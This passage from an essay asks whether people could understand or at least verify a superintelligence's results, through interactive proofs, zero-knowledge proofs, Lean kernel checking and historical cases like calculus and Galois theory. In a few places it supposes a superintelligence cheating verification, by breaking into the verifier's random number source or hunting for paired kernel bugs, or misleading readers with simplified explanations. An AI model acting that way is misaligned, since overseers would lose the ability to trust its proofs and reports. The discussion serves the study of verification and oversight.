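Some writing on AI also takes a version of the pessimistic view. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program's play is uncontainable for a novice, although the novice knows the program will not knock the board over. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people don't and uses them to form plans that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance.

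His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might think of bringing in water from a river. If the same person saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would see no reason to expect it to cool anything. A related page on LessWrong makes the same point about someone in the tenth century who is given an exact blueprint.

The observer does not know the physics. Inside the house, a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates in a pipe. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outdoors, so it gives off heat outside and turns back into liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve, where its pressure drops and it cools, and the cycle repeats.

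A patient teacher could probably have explained this a thousand years ago. The lesson could have started with the porous clay jars that people in hot countries already used to keep water cool by evaporation. A water wheel could have replaced the electric motor in the explanation. The scholar Ibn al-Haytham, who was born around 965 and wrote a major work on optics, could surely have followed it.

The example shows a lack of background knowledge that someone could teach, and the definition allows for this. The LessWrong page says that people would not expect the plan to work "without being told further background facts". It does not imply that they would still fail to understand after hearing those facts. The example is a good reason to doubt that people could judge a machine's plan just by looking at it, but it is not evidence of a permanent limit, because people in the tenth century had the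 same kind of brain as people today.

The amount of background knowledge an explanation requires might still matter. A medieval householder could learn the physics behind an air conditioner, or skip it and feel a working one cool the room. People considering a superintelligence's plan for an economy might need to learn several new sciences first, and they could not test the plan with a quick trial.

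### Concepts inside language models

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent proposal that comes closer to McGinn's idea. It asks whether large language models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. It separates these from scientific ideas that humans would be unlikely to find but could understand once somebody stated them. The air conditioner belongs with those scientific ideas.

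They offer a mathematical argument that there is room for such distinctions. All finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but the possible properties of an idealised, continuous space of internal states are too numerous for any such list, so most of them have no description. The mathematics is correct, but real models store numbers with limited precision and so have only finitely many internal states. Any property of those states can be described by a finite list of the states that have it. The list might be far too long to read, but then the obstacle would be length and not a missing concept.

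Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments have to settle whether models use such distinctions. Researchers can locate a pattern of activity in a model, measure when it appears, and change it to see what happens to the output, even if they can't say what the pattern represents. One existing method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language and then tries to reconstruct the activity from the words. Any part that could never be reconstructed would be a candidate for such a distinction.

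A distinction that a model draws and people don't would only be a candidate for reasoning beyond us, because people can learn new concepts. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, as Pierucci and colleagues mention, and English speakers have no trouble learning the difference. To support the pessimistic view, researchers would have to show that people could not learn the model's distinction even with thousands of examples and a good teacher. Nobody seems to have tested this with a serious candidate.

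### Theories that work but never make sense

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. Humans are representationally closed to something if they cannot produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. People might have a true theory that still makes no sense to them.

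One example given for this view is superposition in quantum mechanics, which allows a particle to be in two places at once. If a particle can reach a detector through either of two slits, physicists find the chance that it arrives by assigning a number to each route, adding the numbers and squaring the size of the result. The numbers can be negative, so they cancel when they are equal and opposite. Particles then arrive at the detector if only one slit is open, but none arrive if both are. A student can learn to predict this in an afternoon but may never be able to picture what the particle is doing.

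Vlerick and Boudry conclude that people can have scientific knowledge of something without grasping it intuitively. They think McGinn has shown, at most, that the true theory of consciousness would feel baffling. This is a strong reply to step 4 of his argument, which depends on what people would find satisfying. But they are slightly unfair to him when they say he overlooks the possibility of having a true theory without grasping it. In his 1989 paper, he discusses the suggestion that people might already have the explanation and mistakenly believe they don't. He rejects it, but for the rather weak reason that he thinks people would be satisfied if they were given P.

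Vlerick and Boudry take such cases to show that science can go on without intuition, but Chomsky thinks similar cases show that scientists have already met a limit and lowered their goals. He says that after Newton, scientists quietly gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. Later generations stopped noticing because they had got used to gravity.

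Which of them is right matters less than it seems for people trying to follow a superintelligence, because people can understand a theory without a mental picture of it. Physicists understand quantum mechanics well enough without one to design new experiments and know when an approximation will fail. If a superintelligence's theories were strange only because people could not picture them, people could still follow them well enough. But if people could only put numbers into the machine's formulas and copy out the answers, they would have a true theory without understanding it. Vlerick and Boudry do not rule that out, and say in a footnote that they have not shown human minds to be open to everything.

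### How anyone could tell

If Deutsch is right, able people who keep working with good tools should make progress on any subject. McGinn's view implies that people will be unable to understand some subjects even when the theory is short. He suspects that the theory of consciousness is fairly simple, and that humans find the problem hard because of its type, not its size. Suppose a machine used a ten-page theory to make excellent predictions, and the best physicists and philosophers could not understand it after decades of patient teaching. That would support McGinn's view if the same people went on mastering longer and more complicated theories in other fields. Failure with a theory of ten million pages would be much weaker evidence, because limited memory and time could explain it.

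Experiments can already find uneven abilities in people. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) cites one on the travelling salesperson problem, in which people look for the shortest route through a set of points. People do much worse when asked for the longest route, and worse even than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. This shows a bias in how people search for answers, not an inability to follow them, since anybody can compare two routes by measuring them.

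Language is another case. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* describes experiments in which the linguist Andrea Moro found languages that are impossible for the brain. In one study, German speakers learned real rules from foreign languages and invented rules that no human language uses, such as putting the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. Activity in a part of the brain important for grammar grew as they learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones. They still learned the invented rules, probably by treating them as a kind of puzzle, so a limit on one mental ability need not limit the whole mind.

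*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* suggests that if people could work out the limits of human thought using their own minds, they could set aside the problems they will never solve. But they would also risk giving up on a problem they could have solved with another century of work.

The opposite mistake, overlooking the limits of our own understanding, is probably easier to make. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says that people think their intelligence is general because they cannot imagine tasks outside their own comprehension. Intelligence tests will not correct this impression, because their designers include only tasks that some humans can do. A mind that cannot grasp a theory may feel puzzled, as McGinn thinks humans do about consciousness, or it may feel no puzzlement at all, like Dennett's monkey.

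A superintelligence might reveal a gap in human understanding by succeeding at things that nobody could explain. It could also hide the gap unintentionally, by giving people a simplified explanation that satisfied them. People can understand a theory well even though it is wrong, as astronomers did for more than a thousand years with Ptolemy's theory, which put the earth at the centre of the universe.

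## The view that checking is enough where understanding fails

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a famous story, Cole presented his factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1 to the American Mathematical Society without saying a word. He worked out the number on one side of the blackboard, multiplied the two factors on the other, got the same 21-digit result, and sat down to applause. The story comes from the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who also reported that Cole had needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, warns that historians distrust many of Bell's stories and that nobody else gives a figure for how long the search took. But it certainly took a great deal of calculation, and anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer in minutes.

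Checking Cole's factorisation of 2⁶⁷ − 1 does not require knowing how he found the factors, though he did explain his method in print. The French friar Marin Mersenne had claimed in 1644 that the number was prime. Édouard Lucas proved him wrong in 1876 but, as ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) mentions, he did not find the factors. A sceptic had to follow Lucas's theory to check his result, but could check Cole's by multiplying.

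Some people would be content to check a superintelligence's results without following its reasoning, as Cole's audience did with him. The mathematician Thomas Hales comes close to this attitude in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization.

### Finding and checking

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that is easy to check. One question of this type is whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 has a factor between 2 and a billion, and Cole's smaller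 factor is the certificate.

Every problem that is easy to solve (P) also has answers that are easy to check (NP), because anyone can check an answer by solving the problem again. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved this since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). A few days after Maier's work appeared, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of discoveries too dangerous to publish, but no solution is public.

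AI systems have settled an algebraic version of the P versus NP question. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that two classes called VP and VNP differ, and that OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that combine the numbers in a square table and differ only in some minus signs. Computers can work out the determinant quickly, but for ordinary numbers no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. This makes it a little more plausible that P and NP differ too, but does not prove it.

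Experts believe there is a general gap between finding and checking, but they have not proved it. Cole's number doesn't prove it either. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) notes that a fast way to factor numbers might exist even if P and NP differ, because factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP.

The case for relying on checks would hold even if finding a proof were not much harder than checking one. Kurt Gödel saw in 1956 that if a machine could find proofs in about as many steps as they have symbols, or the square of that number, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. People could still check its proofs as easily as before. But the machine's results must come with evidence people can check, and many results may have no short certificate like Cole's.

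### Questioning a stronger prover

A verifier can sometimes make up for a missing certificate by asking questions. Aaronson points out that since Euclid, people have mostly thought of a proof as either an explanation that convinces anyone able to follow it or a series of symbols that obeys formal rules. Computer scientists also count as a proof any procedure that can end in a certain way only if the statement is true, or that almost never ends that way if the statement is false. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a far stronger prover and becomes convinced of the statement, with a small, known chance of error.

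The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, is probably the best example. It lets a verifier check the total of an enormous number of terms without adding them up. Take the formula g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 1, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values, 1, 1, 2 and 4, add up to 8. Suppose the prover claims this total and the verifier wants to check it without doing the addition.

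Both work modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, two different formulas of the simple kind 4X + 2 or 5X + 2 can agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of X. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown, X. These give X + 1 and 3X + 1, so the prover sends 4X + 2.
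2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 2 + 6 = 8, which fits the claim.
3. To test whether 4X + 2 is the right formula, the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 17, and tells the prover. The formula gives 70 there, so the prover now has to show that g(17, 0) + g(17, 1) = 70.
4. The prover leaves y as an unknown, Y, and sends g(17, Y), which is 34Y + 18.
5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 18 + 52 = 70, as required.
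6. The verifier picks a second random number, say 40. The formula gives 1,378, which leaves remainder 65.
7. The verifier works out g(17, 40) from the original formula, also gets 65, and accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 9. Sending the true formula, 4X + 2, would immediately expose the false claim, because 2 + 6 is not 9. The prover has to send a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, such as 5X + 2. At 17 this gives 87 instead of 70, so the prover has to defend a second false claim, that g(17, 0) + g(17, 1) = 87. It can send 51Y + 18, which passes because 18 + 69 = 87. But at 40 that formula leaves remainder 38, while the verifier's own calculation gives 65, so the verifier rejects the claim.

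The prover can succeed only by luck. 5X + 2 and 4X + 2 agree at X = 0, so if the verifier had picked 0 instead of 17, the prover could have told the truth from then on. But any false formula agrees with the true one for at most one value, so the prover's chance of escaping is at most 1 in 101 in each round, and at most 2/101, or about 2 percent, over both rounds. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds, because the prover has to send each formula before it learns the random number. If the verifier repeats the whole procedure ten times with new random numbers, the chance that a false claim passes every time is below one in a hundred million billion.

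With only four terms, the verifier would do better to add them up. But if the formula had 300 variables, the sum would have 2³⁰⁰ terms, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, and the verifier would need only 300 rounds and one calculation of its own. It would also need a prime much larger than 101, because the chance of error grows with each round.

In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a general limit on the error. The limit is the number of variables times the degree of the formula, divided by the number of values the verifier can pick from. In their theorem, xy has degree 2, so the limit in the example would be 4/101. They note that one can instead use the highest power of any single variable, which is 1 here and gives 2/101. They wanted a computer to check the mathematics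 because published designs for such systems often contain errors, including one that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

### How much a weak verifier can check

Many questions that don't seem to involve addition can be rewritten as sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then xy is 1 exactly when x and y are both true, and 1 − x is 1 exactly when x is false. Expressions like these can be combined into a formula that equals 1 for every solution to a puzzle and 0 for every other candidate, so adding its values over all candidates gives the number of solutions. Working modulo a large enough prime, a prover can then convince a verifier that a puzzle has no solution by showing that this total is 0. A solution is enough to prove that a puzzle can be solved, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a puzzle has no solution.

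Adi Shamir took this idea further and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Aaronson gives the example of perfect play in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. A complete winning strategy has to cover every series of replies, so on a large board it might be too long to write down. By asking the right questions, a person with a laptop could still become almost certain that the player to move can win.

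Two provers can convince a verifier of even more, provided they cannot communicate during the questioning, like suspects held in separate cells. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that MIP* = RE. MIP* is the class of problems that a fast verifier can check by questioning separated provers who share entangled quantum particles, which give correlated results when measured. RE contains every problem in which a computer search would eventually confirm a "yes", even if the search took longer than the age of the universe. Examples include whether a program will eventually stop and whether a statement has a formal proof. The verifier's work therefore depends on the length of the statement, not the length of its proof. But no procedure of this kind can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops.

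These theorems give strong reason to think that a weak mind can sometimes check the work of a much stronger one. However, they allow the provers unlimited computing power, which a real superintelligence would not have. In the sumcheck protocol with 300 variables, the verifier has little to do, but a prover with no shortcut would have to add up all 2³⁰⁰ terms.

Spot checks can also make a written proof much less work to verify. According to the PCP theorem, a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a reader can become confident of it after looking at just 10 or 20 suitably chosen random bits. The rewriting spreads any mistake in the original proof across so much of the text that a few random samples will probably reveal it.

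### Becoming convinced without learning why

A zero-knowledge proof completely separates verifying a statement from understanding it, because the verifier becomes convinced that the statement is true without learning anything about why. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) traces the idea to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1982.

Aaronson explains it with the wizard Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, and King Arthur, who does not trust him. Merlin claims that two networks, each made of about 10,000 points joined by many lines, are different, and not the same network with its points in a different order. There are far too many orders for Arthur to try them all, so he secretly chooses one of the networks, shuffles its points and asks Merlin which one it came from. Merlin can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, he can only guess,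 because the shuffled copy contains no clue. If Arthur repeats the test 100 times, the chance of Merlin guessing right every time is about one in 10³⁰.

Arthur ends up almost certain that the networks differ, but he doesn't know what the difference is. Merlin told him only which network Arthur had picked each time, and Arthur already knew that. A record of the conversation wouldn't convince a friend, because Arthur could have written the same questions and answers without Merlin's help.

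Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that every statement with an ordinary formal proof also has a zero-knowledge proof of similar size. The prover first turns the proof into a colouring of the points of a network, using three colours, in which no line joins two points of the same colour. The network depends only on the statement and the length of the proof, and it has such a colouring only if a proof of that length exists. The prover then shuffles the three colours and encrypts the colour of each point separately. The verifier picks a line, and the prover reveals the colours at its two ends. They repeat this many times, reshuffling the colours each time. An honest prover reveals only pairs of different colours in random order. A prover without a correct colouring must have at least one line with matching ends, which the verifier will almost certainly find after enough rounds.

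A mathematician could use this method to convince rivals that she had proved a famous conjecture while revealing nothing about the proof except its rough length. A superintelligence could likewise convince all of humanity that it had a proof.

Interactive proofs also rely on assumptions about the prover. Aaronson observes that Merlin could cheat if he could see which network Arthur had picked. This would be a practical worry with a superintelligence, which might be able to break into the computer that generates the verifier's random choices. Some related methods also assume that the prover cannot break a code, which is risky when the prover is far better at mathematics than any human.

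### Why people can trust a proof that nobody will read

A formal proof avoids these assumptions because it involves no secrets or luck, but a computer has to go through every step. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. It has 13 million lines, which Hales reports AI produced in 11 days.

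Lean's kernel can check proofs this long because it handles one small step at a time. In Lean, a proof is an object, like a number or a list, and the statement it proves is its type. Suppose *h* is a proof of A, and *f* is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel accepts *f*(*h*) as a proof of B after checking that *h* has the type *f* takes. The check does not depend on what the step is for. A proof a thousand times longer takes more time and memory to check, but the rules stay the same.

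People also don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Lean includes large programs that help to write proofs, and its creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the main one as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. If one of these programs or an AI system makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for experts to study closely.

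Even so, the kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a gap in the kernel, which failed to check certain expressions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan turned it into a short proof of a plainly false statement, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

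Lean's users can also run independent kernels, written by other people and partly in other programming languages. A disagreement between two kernels reveals bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). But a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug. The file contained the kind of expression that the old nanoda let through, in the place that the official kernel did not check.

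Two programmers rarely make mistakes that let the same false proof through, so independent kernels protect well against accidents. They protect less well against someone who deliberately looks for such a pair of mistakes, and a superintelligence could be very good at that. This danger is serious, but so far it seems mostly theoretical. In December, Joachim Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

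A better defence is to prove that the checker works. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that con-leche can check Lean's whole mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, so that a fault in Lean's compiler would be unlikely to affect both versions.

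This argument could be called circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but the circularity is less serious than it looks. A false theorem would get through only if the official kernel was wrong about con-leche and con-leche also had a mistake that caused it to accept that particular theorem.

Some assumptions remain. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians believe. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) add that every checker depends on compilers, operating systems and chips, and they cite Intel's Pentium processor, which did some divisions wrong in 1994. They conclude that trust in such proofs remains precarious. That seems too pessimistic when several kernels on different machines accept a proof, and human referees can make mistakes too. The size of the largest projects is a more immediate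 problem. In October 2026 one had more than 50 million lines, and de Moura admitted that the current way of running independent kernels could not handle projects that large.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out what people should ask before they believe that Lean has verified a theorem. His questions appear in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, and they matter most when an AI system has written the code:

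1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three. Compiling the code can still be difficult, as Buzzard found when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) names a program called comparator as the tool for the third question. It makes sure that nobody has changed a definition to make the theorem easy. Users can run several kernels to answer the fourth. The Lean community did all this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

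A human still has to answer the first question because, as Lean's reference manual warns, Lean cannot check whether a statement is the intended one. Buzzard's example is an attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

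A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because the kernel will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. Suppose someone trying to state Fermat's theorem wrote that for all positive a, b and c there is *some* n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The proof takes only two lines. If a³ + b³ is not equal to c³, n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = ca³ + cb³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and n = 4 works. The kernel would accept this proof, which is correct but does not prove Fermat's theorem.

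Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines to state, on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false, but it means relying on the machine's success where a person should have read the definitions.

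The Lean code released with a paper sometimes makes no attempt to state the main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been formally checked.

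A kernel cannot certify an explanation either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean proof that accompanied it, and found that they do not correspond. They also proved that no computer program could translate every mathematical text into Lean and always keep its meaning. This result covers arbitrary texts, including ones far more ambiguous than mathematicians normally write, so we can infer little from it about how often translations go wrong. The mismatch between the two Navier–Stokes proofs matters for anyone who hopes to learn from a superintelligence, because a machine might provide a correct formal proof along with a clear English explanation that gives different reasons, or bad ones. The kernel would confirm the theorem, and readers might wrongly take this as confirmation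 of the explanation too.

### Truths without a short certificate

Some true claims are much harder to check than others that look similar. The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, and anyone with a laptop can check such a colouring in a moment. No such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. Researchers proved this in 2016 with a huge computer search, and Yu and Jia put the size of the resulting certificate at about 200 terabytes. Checking it takes around two days on a modern computing cluster. The proof of a similar result, about the fifth Schur number, took up 2 petabytes, ten times as much.

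Nobody has shown that these are the shortest possible proofs, and somebody may yet find one that fits on a page. But there is no general reason to expect one, and Gödel's speed-up theorem implies that, within a given formal system, some provable statements have only extremely long proofs. The sumcheck protocol could spare the verifier from checking a long proof by treating the claim about 7,825 as a claim that the number of good colourings is 0. But without a shortcut, the prover would have to handle up to 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, which is hopeless even for a superintelligence.

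The difference matters because what people most want to know about a machine's plan is often whether anything could go wrong with it. A critic who claims that the plan has a fatal flaw can point to the flaw, so that claim is like Cole's result. The claim that the plan has no fatal flaw is more like the one about 7,825, because a superintelligence might have good reasons to believe it but no short proof to show anyone.

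### Claims that nobody can state in Lean

Most practical claims have no formal statement. Software is one of the easier cases, since programs follow exact rules, but even there people can forget to specify something they care about. The blog jmason.ie (2026) quotes a test of a program that had been proved correct in Lean. Across 105 million runs, the testers found no memory errors of the kinds they looked for in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which nobody had written a specification to rule out. The other was in the supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct.

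A plan for an economy would be much harder to check. Economists could write a model with exact equations and ask the superintelligence to prove that, in the model, unemployment stays below 5 percent. The kernel could confirm this even if the proof had a billion lines. But it could not confirm that the model describes the real economy, or that people would be happy with the plan's effects on everything the model left out. Those are also the questions on which a superintelligence would be most likely to know something that people don't.

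For some practical claims, an experiment can take the place of a proof. If a machine designs a better battery, engineers can build one and measure it without knowing why it works. Testing gives much less certainty than a formal proof, because the battery might fail after ten years or catch fire in conditions that nobody tested. Someone who understands the design may be able to predict such failures instead of waiting for them. A plan that a country can try only once can't be tested first, so people would have to judge the arguments for it, perhaps by watching two AI systems debate.

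## Whether the history of mathematics shows that hard ideas become teachable

The history of mathematics offers some encouragement to people who hope to understand a superintelligence and not only check its answers. Several ideas that the best mathematicians of their day could barely follow are now assigned as homework. If hard ideas generally become teachable, a machine's reasoning might baffle experts at first and still be taught in classrooms a few generations later.

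### Calculus from Leibniz to the school syllabus

Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz did so independently in the 1670s. Neither made it easy to learn. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) mentions that Newton sent his method to Leibniz as an anagram. Even when solved, the anagram only stated, in Latin, which problem the method dealt with. Leibniz published six pages of rules in 1684, with misprints and hardly any proofs. Jakob Bernoulli, one of Europe's best mathematicians, wrote to Leibniz for help in 1687. By the time Leibniz replied in 1690, Jakob and his brother Johann had worked out the method themselves.

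One of the rules concerns products. Suppose both sides of a rectangle, *x* and *y*, are growing. How fast does the area grow? Leibniz wrote *dx* and *dy* for infinitely small increases in the sides, and his derivation runs closely parallel to the modern one:

| | Leibniz, 1670s | A modern textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Increases in the sides | *dx* and *dy*, infinitely small | Δ*x* and Δ*y*, ordinary numbers, over an ordinary time *h* |
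| Increase in the area | *x dy* + *y dx* + *dx dy* | *x*Δ*y* + *y*Δ*x* + Δ*x*Δ*y* |
| Average rate of growth | Leibniz skips this step | *x*(Δ*y*/*h*) + *y*(Δ*x*/*h*) + (Δ*x*/*h*)Δ*y* |
| The last term | Drop it, because it is infinitely small beside the others | It tends to 0 as *h* shrinks, because Δ*y* does |
| Result | *d*(*xy*) = *x dy* + *y dx* | (*xy*)′ = *xy*′ + *yx*′ |

If the sides measure 10 and 20 centimetres and grow at 3 and 2 centimetres per second, the rule gives 10 × 2 + 20 × 3 = 80 square centimetres per second. The average rate of growth over the next *h* seconds is exactly 80 + 6*h*, where the 6*h* comes from the term that Leibniz dropped.

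The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this kind of reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734). He argued that dropping a term is a mistake if the increases are not zero, and that nothing has grown if they are. He called Newton's vanishing increments "ghosts of departed quantities". Newton had tried to avoid the extra term in his *Principia* (1687) by starting each side half an increase below its value and ending half an increase above, which makes the unwanted parts cancel. Berkeley replied that this measures the growth of a different rectangle. He was right about the logic, and he never denied that the answers were correct. For more than a century, mathematicians used calculus and checked its results against the motions of the planets without a satisfactory explanation of why it worked, and its inventors could not have given them one.

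The account of calculus that eventually satisfied people came out of teaching. Joseph-Louis Lagrange based calculus on infinite series in his lectures at the École Polytechnique in Paris. Gamburd describes how Augustin-Louis Cauchy's limits later replaced the series at the same school, and connects the new rigour with the school's need to teach. Limits meet Berkeley's objection because *h* never has to become zero. A limit of 80 means that the average growth stays as close to 80 as anyone demands once *h* is small enough. For a difference of less than 0.01, any *h* below 1/600 of a second will do.

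The better definition did not bring calculus to teenagers. Cauchy's own students booed him in 1821, and the school's council pressed him to spend less time on foundations. Most school courses still treat limits informally. Notation and exercises probably did more for beginners. If *z* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *x*, Leibniz's notation gives *dz*/*dx* = (*dz*/*dy*)(*dy*/*dx*), which is easy to remember because it looks like cancelling a fraction. Cambridge kept Newton's dots until the 1810s, when Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock campaigned for Leibniz's notation. They translated a French textbook by Sylvestre Lacroix and then published a large collection of examples to go with it. Calculus became a normal school subject only in the twentieth century.

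Learners also have more ways to understand calculus than Leibniz's first readers did. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American geometer William Thurston (1994) lists seven ways of thinking about a derivative, including as a slope, as an instantaneous speed, and as what one sees of a curve under an ever stronger microscope. He remembered taking in each as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. He then skips to number 37, which involves the "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", to warn that a picture that is clear to one person can intimidate another.

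### A memoir that the referees could not follow

In 1831 the nineteen-year-old Évariste Galois sent the French Academy of Sciences a memoir about which equations can be solved with a formula. The referees were Siméon Poisson, a leading mathematical physicist, and Lacroix, whose textbook the Cambridge students had translated. They reported that they had made every effort to understand the proof, but that it was not clear or detailed enough for them to judge. Galois died after a duel the following year.

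The formula for quadratic equations uses a square root, and longer formulas built from square and cube roots solve equations of degree three and four. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula solves every equation of degree five. Galois found a test for whether a particular equation can be solved this way. The test depends on which rearrangements of the equation's solutions keep every true statement about them true, counting only statements that use arithmetic and fractions.

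The equation (*x*² − 2)(*x*² − 3) = 0 has four solutions, √2, −√2, √3 and −√3, and there are 24 ways to rearrange them. But swapping only √2 and √3 turns the true statement √2 + (−√2) = 0 into the false statement √3 + (−√2) = 0. Only four rearrangements keep every such statement true: swapping √2 with −√2, swapping √3 with −√3, doing both or doing neither. These four make up the equation's group, which breaks down into two pieces of size two, one for each square root.

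Galois proved that a formula built from roots exists exactly when the group breaks down completely into pieces in which one rearrangement, repeated, produces all the others. For *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0, all 120 rearrangements of the five solutions pass, and this group breaks down into a piece of size two and a piece of size sixty. No single rearrangement in the piece of size sixty produces all the others, and that piece does not break down any further, so the equation has no such formula.

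Joseph Liouville published Galois's memoir in 1846, and Camille Jordan built a long treatise around Galois's ideas in 1870. In the 1940s Emil Artin gave the theory the form that many courses now follow, in fewer than a hundred pages of lecture notes. Galois's proof had depended on a cleverly chosen combination of all the solutions of an equation, from which he could recover each one. Artin instead used the symmetries themselves and some linear algebra. Third-year mathematics students now cover the theory in a term.

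Poisson's failure to understand Galois's proof is a good reason not to trust an expert's first impression that something is incomprehensible. He lacked preparation that any third-year student now has, since nobody in 1831 had a general definition of a group or a field (a system of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). But students today learn Artin's easier proof of Galois's conclusion instead of the one Poisson couldn't follow. If a superintelligence's ideas became teachable in the same way, people might understand its theorems very well without ever following its proofs.

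### Sixty-eight pages and their explanations

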